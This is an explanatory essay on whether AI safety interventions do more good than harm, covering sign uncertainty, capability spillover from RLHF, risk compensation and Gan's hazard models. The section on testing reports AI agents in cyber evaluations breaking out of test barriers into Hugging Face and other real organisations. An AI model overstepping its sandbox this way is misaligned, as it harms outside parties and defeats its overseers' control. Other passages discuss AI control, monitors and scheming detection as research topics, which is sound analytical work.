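# Judging whether AI safety interventions do more good than harm

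## What it means not to know whether an action helps or harms

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. An *intervention* is any deliberate action meant to reduce harm from AI, such as research, advocacy, regulation or funding. Interventions have side effects, some of which can make AI more dangerous. A training method that makes AI models more obedient may also make them easier to sell, which brings money to the companies that build them. A public warning about a powerful technology may persuade a government to build it first.

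An intervention has a positive *sign* if it makes things better overall than they would have been without it, and a negative sign if it makes them worse. *Sign uncertainty* means not knowing which sign an intervention has.

In 80,000 Hours' October 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at the AI company Anthropic, said he tends to think the odds are worse than 51 to 49. He expects the figure to approach "50+ε%", where ε is very small, as people learn of more considerations. He still called AI safety a great cause to work in, and said he has to live with the possibility that his own ultimate effect will be negative.

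His example was research that detects whether an AI model is scheming against its developers and trains it not to. Such research may draw people away from another approach that would have worked. It may also work reasonably well but leave developers thinking the problem is closer to solved than it is. Wiblin added that a group of people could use the resulting control over AI to seize power.

These odds depend on how far ahead one looks. Karnofsky was judging projects by their effect on the next several billion years. Wiblin thought 60 to 40 was fair over 20 to 50 years for research on security and on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Karnofsky broadly agreed that smaller aims allow better odds. He also said that malaria bed nets are very close to 50/50 if one counts their effects on all future generations. He saw a further difficulty in AI because, for almost any aim,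 some coalition wants the exact opposite, whereas almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable disease.

The odds that one project helps also differ from the odds that the whole field does. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling every kind of safety work would be only 51% likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed, because noise falls as the sample grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each project independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. The total is then positive about 54% of the time for a hundred projects and about 98% of the time for ten thousand. Real projects share assumptions, however, and if most of them share a mistaken one, adding projects adds harm. Elias Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, put the chance that the field has done more good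 than harm so far at about 60%, with very low confidence. His estimate and Karnofsky's view are both guesses, and neither man claimed to have measured the effects.

### Expected value, baseline and standard

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of preventing 100 deaths and a 49% chance of causing 100. Its expected value is 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100, or 2 lives saved. If the harmful outcome would kill 110 people instead, the expected value is 51 − 53.9, or 2.9 lives lost. The project is still more likely to help than to harm, but its expected value is now negative, because when the odds are nearly even, a small difference in the size of the outcomes can determine whether the sum is positive or negative.

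High stakes can make such odds worth taking. If a project will either save a million lives or cause a million deaths, a 51% chance of saving them gives an expected gain of 20,000 lives. This is roughly why Karnofsky recommends the work despite his estimate, although he also says that uncertainty about whether it helps or harms keeps AI from being orders of magnitude better than other causes.

Whether an action helps or harms also depends on the *baseline*, the course of action it is compared against. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of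 about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

That result assumes that the alternative is never launching. Bostrom stresses that never launching is itself dangerous, since 170,000 people die every day. At a 50% risk of annihilation, launching now is much better than never launching, but it may be worse than launching later, after more safety research. When Bostrom adds time to his model, higher initial risks justify longer delays, typically of a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow.

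The result depends just as much on the *standard of value*, meaning whose good counts and how much. Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. If everyone who might be born later also counts, extinction is a vastly greater loss, and he cites his own 2003 work, which showed that by this standard even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that choosing the best timing all things considered would mean weighing factors the paper leaves out. Two people may therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether faster AI is good, only because they use different baselines or standards.

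### Crucial considerations and deliberation ladders

Even with both fixed, a new argument can reverse the answer. In his July 2014 Oxford talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom described a hiker with a map and a compass working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing anywhere. The work on speed and weight no longer matters, because the hiker may be walking the wrong way. Bostrom called such a discovery a *crucial consideration*, meaning an argument or fact that, if taken into account, would overturn a plan's direction rather than merely adjust it.

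Bostrom called a series of crucial considerations that point in alternating directions a *deliberation ladder*. His first example was voting. The argument goes that I should vote, to put the better candidate in office. But one vote almost never decides an election, so I should do something more useful. Then again, millions of lives depend on the result, so even a tiny chance of deciding it makes voting worthwhile. But if the election is that close, either the candidates are about equally good or voters are poor judges of them, so I should stay at home. Bostrom added several more steps and said he stopped only because he ran out of energy.

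He thought such ladders especially likely when people try to do the most good for the whole long-run future. Nobody has had feedback on steering a civilisation over billions of years, whereas billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results. Even small actions become hard to judge. A secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department saves everyone time but, by Bostrom's reasoning, may make the world worse, because the main effect could be that AI arrives slightly sooner.

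A ladder for AI safety can start from this question: should a funder pay for research that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably?

1. Yes. A model that does what its developers ask is less likely to pursue aims of its own, such as taking power from people.
2. No. The cryptographer Wei Dai, in an essay that appears in part in the collection *Quotes*, separates safety problems that company leaders can see and understand from problems they tend to miss. Leaders hold back a model while a visible problem remains open. Solving that problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems nobody in charge has noticed.
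3. Yes. Companies will deploy powerful models soon in any case. Karnofsky, in the 80,000 Hours interview, expects that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.
4. No. A reliably obedient model is useful to whoever gives it orders, including someone who is planning to seize power.
5. Yes. Obedient models of roughly human ability could do safety research themselves. Karnofsky thinks even a few months of this could yield millions of person-years of work before much more capable systems arrive.
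6. No. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition gives companies reason to put both human and AI labour into making models more capable, so safety research may get little of it.

The sixth step may not be the last. Karnofsky also notes that lawmakers will respond to how tractable the problem looks in light of alignment research, which could lead to stricter or laxer rules.

The answer depends on the sizes of the benefits and harms, such as how many months of preparation the research takes away and how much a month is worth. Each rung changes only some of these sizes, so the most recent one should not decide the matter alone. The third rung weakens the second, because research cannot bring deployment forward by much if deployment is coming soon anyway, but it does not affect the fourth. Bostrom advised changing one's estimates by less than a new argument seems to justify,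 because new crucial considerations keep turning up.

In the same talk, he still tentatively judged the sign of some developments by their effect on *existential risk*, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. He wanted AI to arrive somewhat more slowly and progress on controlling it to be faster.

### Two ways for an intervention to fail

A critic can object to an intervention's goal, or accept the goal but doubt that the intervention will achieve it. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of doubt using a framework credited to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has *outcome robustness* if the change it aims at would be good under every reasonable way of valuing the results, and *implementation robustness* if it brings about that change without side effects that outweigh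 it.

DiGiovanni applies both tests to AI control, meaning safeguards meant to keep an AI system from doing damage even if its aims differ from its developers'. He sorts long-run futures into four types. In the first three, the values that become permanent are those of rogue AI, relatively benevolent humans, or relatively malevolent humans. The fourth covers all other outcomes. To find the total effect of control work, he multiplies the change it causes in each type's probability by that type's value, then adds the four products.

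Control work aims to make futures under rogue AI less likely. Outcome robustness fails if such futures might be no worse than the human ones that replace them. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether they are worse, since people might reflect less or cooperate less than AI systems would. In one of his examples, control work makes a rogue future two percentage points less likely and a benevolent human future one point more likely. He values the rogue future at 0.7 on an arbitrary scale. The total effect is +0.0058 if the benevolent future is worth 2.0, but −0.0122 if it is worth only 0.2 and nothing else changes.

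Implementation robustness can fail even if everyone agrees that rogue AI is the worse result. Companies that install control measures may grow complacent and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, control work makes a rogue future half a percentage point less likely, and the total effect is +0.0005. If the work instead makes that future half a percentage point more likely, with the added probability coming from the "other" futures, the total effect is −0.0045.

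DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up. They show that the sign can flip within ranges he considers reasonable, but not how often it does. He then argues for *cluelessness*, the view that nobody has good grounds for ranking such actions by their total consequences.

In *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one commenter objected to his advice to favour robust projects, meaning those that are good across many scenarios and moral views. The commenter thought this looked like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that can lead people to turn down the option with the higher expected value. But the commenter allowed that the preference makes sense if people tend to overrate the benefits of their projects and underrate the harms, as Karnofsky believes they do.

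### A team with a training method

In this invented example, a small team has developed a training method that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably. Imagine a million possible futures, all equally likely as far as the team can tell. Publishing the method averts a catastrophe in 100 of them, which lowers the overall risk by one hundredth of a percentage point.

The team has three options. It can publish the method, which lets every developer use it, including careless ones. It can share the method privately with the safety teams at AI developers, which reaches fewer people and relies on those teams to use it. Or it can do nothing, which is the baseline for the other two. Even if the team does nothing, another group may find the method later.

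For now the team judges outcomes by counting catastrophes, treating them all as equally bad. By that standard, publishing has a positive sign if its side effects cause catastrophes in fewer than 100 of the million futures, and a negative sign if they cause catastrophes in more than 100. Even if publishing has a positive sign, private sharing might be better.

The team first asks whether the method would speed up dangerous capabilities, whether developers would take more risks because they trust it, and what side effects publicity about it and any resulting rules would have. It then tests these worries by looking at whether the AI safety movement has sped up AI in the past.

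It then examines its standard of value, asking whether preventing extinction is good on every reasonable moral view and how much weight to give arguments about aliens and simulated worlds. Next, it weighs the opposing arguments together and decides what to do if the balance stays unknown. Finally, it considers whether to wait and learn more, whether to act alone when others disagree, and whether one of the actions that people most often call reliably good would be a better use of its time.

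## Checking whether technical safety work speeds up dangerous capabilities

A *capability spillover* happens when work meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable. It can do harm because more capable systems can cause more damage, and because earlier gains leave less time to prepare. Some spillover is hard to avoid. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that a system that does what its developer intends is also more useful to that developer.

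Their paper, written for governments and foundations that fund alignment research, lists four ways such research can backfire. The research may advance capabilities more than safeguards, or give people a false sense of security. It may make a system safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for everyone else. It may also make a system obey someone who wants to misuse it. The paper roughly ranks these risks by expected harm and puts the one about capabilities first.

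### How safety work can add to capabilities

The simplest way safety work can speed up dangerous capabilities is by increasing sales, because a developer can spend what it earns from a more obedient model on training a stronger one. Rivals may also invest more when they see the product succeed. Guest and colleagues mention that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Better models also help researchers write code and run experiments, which speeds up work on the next generation of models.

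Safety work can also remove an obstacle to deployment. A developer that has reduced a model's risks will feel comfortable using it in more settings. Research that explains how a model reaches its decisions could help a company satisfy rules that require such explanations, and so release the model sooner.

Safety research can directly produce ideas that make models more capable. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts, may help people detect deception, but it may also suggest better designs. One team that found a way for models to handle longer texts credited interpretability research with inspiring the work. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental contributions add much, since many people are already trying to make models more capable.

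People and money can also move from safety to capability work. The two fields need similar skills and hardware, so a course for safety researchers also trains people whom capability teams want to hire. Schmied lists this talent pipeline among the ways safety efforts could do harm, but gives no figures for how many people move. The harm also depends on what those people would have done otherwise, because someone who would have joined a capability team anyway adds little to it. Safety funding can go to capability work if researchers describe that work as safety research, which is easiest when a grant programme defines safety loosely.

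Finally, testing can itself cause harm. To learn whether an AI agent could carry out a cyberattack, evaluators have to let it try, and the barriers around the test may fail. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In these cases the harm came from the safety tests, without any new product or research idea. But if developers skipped such tests, they would learn what their agents can do only after releasing them.

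### The dispute over RLHF

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that also improved products. It trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers.

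In the standard version, if the reward model scores answer A at a and answer B at b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the original model by trial and error so its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much.

The effect of RLHF depends on what the raters reward. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible. An outside tester found that this early version tried to satisfy any request, however harmful. OpenAI then used RLHF again to make the model refuse harmful requests.

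Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the method, defended his 2017–2020 work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He answered the charge that it sped up AI by arguing that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because he thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more later, but thought other people would probably have developed it by then anyway. He did not claim that all RLHF research is good, and he warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

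Christiano also expected safety research in general to cause only a small share of capability progress, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed AI up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less. He argued that avoiding RLHF would at best create an *overhang*, a set of easy improvements that somebody could make quickly later.

Critics replied that ChatGPT had just shown how valuable RLHF was. In the comments under Christiano's post, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. The same critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Someone estimated in reply that such an increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), by one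 or two weeks. The same person estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks in total.

The critic thought the estimate of one or two weeks was too low, because money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and so might speed it up three to five times as much. That would raise the estimate to between three and ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies.

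It is hard to establish how much of this was due to RLHF. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and used full RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Some people who compared the two saw only a modest improvement, but the models may also have differed in their other training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, which may explain much of its success. As evidence that RLHF mattered, the critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly that the critic considered it unsellable. The case suggests that RLHF was worth a great deal if Microsoft trained Sydney with the best alternative, but the claim that it did so was a guess.

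Another argument, from one commenter, was that Christiano's work had no effect if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. The reply was that developing something sooner or differently has effects even if others would eventually develop it. If the work did speed up AI, that harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. The benefits are also in doubt. A commenter considered it a strong argument against the work's impact that most follow-up research to RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time.

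The dispute is unsettled. The estimates of one to four weeks and $10 billion are informal guesses, and nobody in the exchange put a number on how much RLHF lowered the risk of catastrophe. In a November 2025 discussion, one commenter still used RLHF as the main example of safety work that fixes visible faults while making hidden ones worse. By 2026, Schmied described the worry about RLHF as historical and reported that people now raise the same worry about interpretability and model evaluations.

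### Solving the problems that leaders can see

That November 2025 discussion followed Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the essay behind the second rung of the deliberation ladder. Dai calls a problem *legible* if leaders can see or understand it and *illegible* if they tend to miss it. Dai argues that solving a legible problem brings deployment forward, so work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

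By this reasoning, explaining a hidden problem to the people in charge is almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait for a solution. The same reasoning implies that a useful project can become harmful. Once a team's findings have persuaded companies to take an obscure problem seriously, the team should move on to another problem that is still hidden, if there is one. Dai's candidates for hidden problems, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), include the danger of relying on AI systems for safety research before they are good at philosophy.

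The argument holds only if leaders hold back models with known faults. One commenter doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy regardless, solving a legible problem does little to hasten deployment and makes the deployed model safer. Another commenter pointed out that legibility is a matter of degree, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to make others understand it.

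Some problems may also have to be solved in order. Dai restates Christiano's defence of RLHF as the claim that researchers may need to align current models, a legible problem, before they can learn to align much stronger ones. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

One commenter objected that such arguments scare people away from new, practical ideas about alignment by making them fear advancing capabilities, and thought this had slowed safety progress more than it had slowed AI. Another commenter had the opposite impression but doubted that anyone could study the question objectively.

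### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety benchmarks may partly measure general capability, so funders who favour work that improves safety scores may not avoid spillovers. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on general tests, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, into one capability score. They then checked how closely safety benchmark scores tracked it across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly and positively with general capability.

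When scores on a safety benchmark correlate with general capability across models, a higher score may only mean that a model is more capable. Or the benchmark may measure a real safety problem that shrinks as models improve, in which case companies will make progress on it without help from a safety funder. The correlation cannot show whether a particular safety method advances capabilities. Testing one model's safety and capability before and after applying the method is a more direct check, but it would still miss capability gains that come through sales and investment.

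### A model of spillover

If safety research advances capabilities a little, whether it still lowers the overall risk depends on the size of the spillover. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that at first gives half its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers an 18-month *takeoff period*, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI during this period if the company makes no changes. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

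To represent spillover, Gan counts each unit of computing power used for safety as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Suppose the company raises its safety share from 5% to 14.5% by using less computing power to serve customers, and keeps capability research at 50%. The effective input to capability research rises by 3.7%, from 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 51 to 50 + 0.2 × 14.5 = 52.9. Since the speed of progress in the model grows with the square root of this input, research speeds up by about 1.8%.

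The extra safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58.1% without spillover and to 58.7% with it, so spillover cancels only about 4% of the benefit. Spillover matters more for planning, because a regulator who knew about it could require more safety research at the same cost to customers and bring the probability down to about 53%.

These results assume that safety research works. Gan also shows that if safety research teaches researchers nothing, moving computing power to it from capability research raises the danger, as long as having dangerous models around is itself risky. The company then spends more months with such models and is no better protected.

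### The value of a month

To compare the time lost to a spillover with a safety benefit, one has to know the *value of a month*, which is how much the risk of catastrophe falls if dangerous AI arrives one month later. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan calculates this value for three companies racing through the same takeoff period.

Gan measures risk as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. Adding up the hazard over time gives the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

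The hazard has two parts. *State hazard* comes from having a model in use, so it builds up every month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it depends on how far capabilities advance, not how long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slower progress leaves more time to gain this knowledge before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of state hazard at each level.

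For the racing companies, each month saved raises the cumulative hazard, H, by 0.083. At a 75% probability of catastrophe, a small change in H changes that probability by only a quarter as much, because only 25% of futures are still safe. Each month saved therefore raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.25 × 0.083, which is about 2.1 percentage points rather than 8.3.

The companies race despite this because each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, while arriving early improves its chance of winning the market. If a common rule made them all slow down in the way that was best for them as a group, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. A month would then be worth only 0.25% of cumulative hazard, far less than in a fast race.

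The value of an extra month turns negative when the added exposure outweighs the added knowledge. Suppose all the danger is state hazard, with a constant rate h before any protection, and safety knowledge multiplies that rate by e^−σt after t months. The cumulative hazard over T months is then (h/σ)(1 − e^−σT), which always grows with T. If h is 2% a month and σ is 0.086, extending the period from 18 to 19 months raises the cumulative hazard from about 0.183 to 0.187. Delay does harm here because stronger models are no more dangerous than the ones already in use, so the extra month adds exposure without making any later step safer. In Gan's main scenario, the value of a month is also negative at every speed if safety research produces no knowledge.

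Gan presents these figures as a scenario. They depend heavily on the AI Futures Project's judgements that the risk is 75% at full speed and that strict safety rules would cut it to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. The model also leaves out people who would die of other causes during a delay, whom Bostrom counts when he asks how long to wait for superintelligence.

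### The team's estimate

In the invented case, publishing the training method averts a catastrophe in 100 of a million futures, which lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Suppose publishing also brings dangerous AI forward by 0.01 month, about seven hours. If losing a month raises the risk by 1 percentage point, losing 0.01 month raises it by 0.01 points, and publishing breaks even.

With Gan's figure for racing companies, 2.08 points before rounding, the seven-hour speed-up causes a catastrophe in about 208 of the million futures. Publishing prevents 100, so it causes about 108 more catastrophes than it prevents. With Gan's figure, any speed-up of more than about three and a half hours outweighs the benefit.

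Other assumptions change whether the result is positive or negative. The table uses the team's invented benefit and speed-up throughout. For the 25% and 10% cases, it scales down Gan's hazard in proportion but keeps the 18-month takeoff period.

| Scenario | Value of a month (percentage points) | Catastrophes caused, per million futures | Net effect of publishing, per million futures |
|---|---|---|---|
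| Full speed, 75% risk | 2.1 | 208 | −108 |
| Full speed, 25% risk | 1.3 | 129 | −29 |
| Full speed, 10% risk | 0.6 | 57 | +43 |
| Common rule, 6% risk | 0.2 | 24 | +76 |

If the value of a month were negative, say −0.5 points, the speed-up would itself prevent 50 catastrophes, and the net effect would be +150.

The seven-hour estimate is as uncertain as the value of a month. The estimate for ChatGPT, one to four weeks, is roughly 24 to 96 times as large, so the team is assuming that its method has a few percent of the effect of one of the most successful product launches in history. Gan's values apply to months within the takeoff period. If publication makes that period start seven hours sooner without shortening it, the loss is seven hours of preparation before takeoff, which may be worth more or less than seven hours during it.

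Private sharing might reduce the speed-up. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider giving findings that help both safety and capabilities only to people working on safeguards. They add that secrecy will often be the wrong choice because it makes it harder for others to check and improve the work. In the team's case, sharing privately is better than publishing if it prevents more harm from faster AI than it loses in safety benefits. Using Gan's figure of 2.1 points, a private release that caused no speed-up would be better than publishing even if it averted only one catastrophe in a million futures.

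## Checking whether safety measures invite more risk or false confidence

The team estimated 100 averted catastrophes by assuming that developers behave the same way with the new training method as without it. But developers may take more risks, for example by letting models control bank accounts or power grids because they trust the method to keep the models obedient. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity safer, or makes it feel safer.

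### Seat belts and riskier driving

The best-known case comes from road safety. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that Sam Peltzman found in a 1975 study that these rules had not reduced total deaths. He reasoned that drivers have a "demand for risk", so better protection leads them to drive less carefully. He concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

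Risk compensation can cancel part of a safety measure's benefit, all of it, or more than all of it. Suppose a device would prevent 100 deaths if nobody drove differently. If riskier driving then causes 30 deaths, the offset is partial and the device saves 70 lives on balance. If it causes 100, the offset is full and the device saves nobody on balance. If it causes 130, the result is a reversal, and 30 more people die than would have died without the device. Peltzman claimed a full offset.

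Later studies mostly found less risk compensation. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes. Cars that had to meet the standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's account implies more.

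Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the devices' protective effect appeared to be far larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. These studies suggest that compensation usually offsets at most a modest part of the benefit of road safety measures. However, they are about forty years old and cover one kind of regulation in one country.

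AI developers may offset safety measures by taking more risks, and may do so more than drivers do. A careless driver risks his own life to save a few minutes, while a company that deploys a model carelessly mostly endangers other people and may win a large market. We can't measure how much this matters because there are no crash statistics for AI catastrophes.

### When the measure does not work

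*False reassurance* occurs when people believe that a measure works but it does not. Any extra risk they take as a result is a net harm. Risk compensation can follow a measure that does protect people, in which case the protection has to be weighed against the extra risk.

Many measures work, but less well than people think. Suppose developers believe an automatic monitor stops 90% of harmful actions by AI agents. Without it, the agents would cause 100 accidents a year. Because the developers trust the monitor, they use three times as many agents, which would cause 300 accidents a year without it. If the monitor really stops 90%, 30 accidents remain, fewer than the original 100. If it stops only half, 150 remain. With three times as many agents, the monitor does more harm than good unless it stops at least two-thirds of the accidents.

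*Safety-washing* means presenting a product or a piece of research as better for safety than it is. Given the correlation that Ren and colleagues found, a company may do this sincerely, by reporting ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. Safety-washing causes false reassurance only if a decision-maker, such as a regulator, a customer or one of the company's own managers, believes it.

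Honest testing counters false reassurance, since people who learn that a measure does not work can stop relying on it. It does less to prevent risk compensation, because a developer who knows exactly how much protection a measure gives may still choose to deploy faster because of it.

### The doomed rock climber

A safety measure that works only for a while might also do harm, because the eventual failure could be worse. In *AI safety* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Falling now will break a few bones, but falling from higher up may kill her, so a bystander who cares about her should refuse.

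Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. *Certain failure.* We are sure that an AI safety failure will occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
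4. *Common decency.* We should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument requires only that later failures be worse on average, so it allows for a climber who lands on pillows after a high fall or on spikes after a low one. It does not apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not help them become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects its conclusion to say which premise is false.

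*Optimism* here means rejecting the first premise and holding that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, so that a failure may never come. Making failures rarer is not enough, because if a failure is still certain to happen eventually, delaying it only makes it worse. But measures that could prevent failure altogether can reduce expected harm, even if they would make a failure worse when it did happen. Suppose that AI without safety measures is certain to cause a failure that kills 1 million people, and that a failure with them would kill 10 million. The measures then reduce expected deaths if they bring the chance of failure below 10%.

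Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough, for three reasons. The first, *bottlenecking*, is that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. The second, the *perfection barrier*, is that near-perfect control gets steadily harder to achieve, while even random use of great power does damage. The third, *equilibrium fluctuation*, is that if AI's power to protect and its power to harm become evenly matched, the power to harm will sometimes be greater by chance.

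These are good reasons to think failure is likely if AI keeps growing more powerful for a long time. They do not make it certain, and AI's power may plateau. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways humanity might survive AI, two of which involve such a plateau.

*Mitigation* is meant to make the second premise false by making failures less harmful, as a safety net does for a climber. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that mitigation faces the same obstacles and that some damage, such as death, is permanent. They add that mitigation might make the time of failure less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows steeply with the time before failure. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 2 or year 8, the average year is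 still 5, but the expected damage is 34.

The paper concedes that an AI safety measure might both delay failure and limit the damage. Handles fixed to a cliff might let a climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea overall. The second premise, that failure is worse when AI is more powerful, may also stop holding at some level of power. Once AI can kill everyone, more power makes failure worse only if some outcomes are worse than extinction, and the paper says there may be such outcomes.

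*Holism* is the view that safety measures do make the first failure worse but should be judged by everything else that happens as well. In the paper's clearest example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack worse, because the terrorist then starts with the town, but saving it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues classify holism as a challenge to the third premise, but their example seems to count against the second, because it shows that a worse first failure can be part of a better outcome overall.

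They answer that AI differs from this example, because nobody can be sure that later disasters will come, and an early one might prompt people to prevent them. Safety measures might also attract funding and bring the final catastrophe closer. Other holists argue that a severe first failure would teach people more, or that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The authors reply to the point about learning that the same reasoning applies to every later climb. But if the first bad fall persuaded people to give up climbing for good, there would be no later climbs. The authors call that hope naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

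A reader commenting on an online post of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues objected that many safety advocates mainly want to halt development. Chalk helps a climber go higher, but a halt keeps her where she is. The third premise is false of a permanent halt, so the argument does not count against one. The paper lists a ban on some AI research among the policies its conclusion might support. The argument may still apply to a temporary pause. If researchers use the pause to develop better safeguards, and companies then build far more powerful systems, the first failure may still come at a higher level of power.

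Applying the argument to a particular measure requires estimating how much the measure lowers the chance of ever having a failure and how much worse it makes a failure that still happens. Both depend on how companies respond to the extra safety and to one another.

### What racing companies do with extra safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. If a developer doubles the computing power it spends on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

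2^(α − θβ)

Here α measures how strongly safety responds to computing power, β measures how strongly performance does, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the factor is about 0.71, which lowers odds of 9 to 1 (a 90% chance) to about 6.4 to 1 (86%). If θ is instead 0.5, the factor is about 1.19, which raises the chance from 90% to about 91%.

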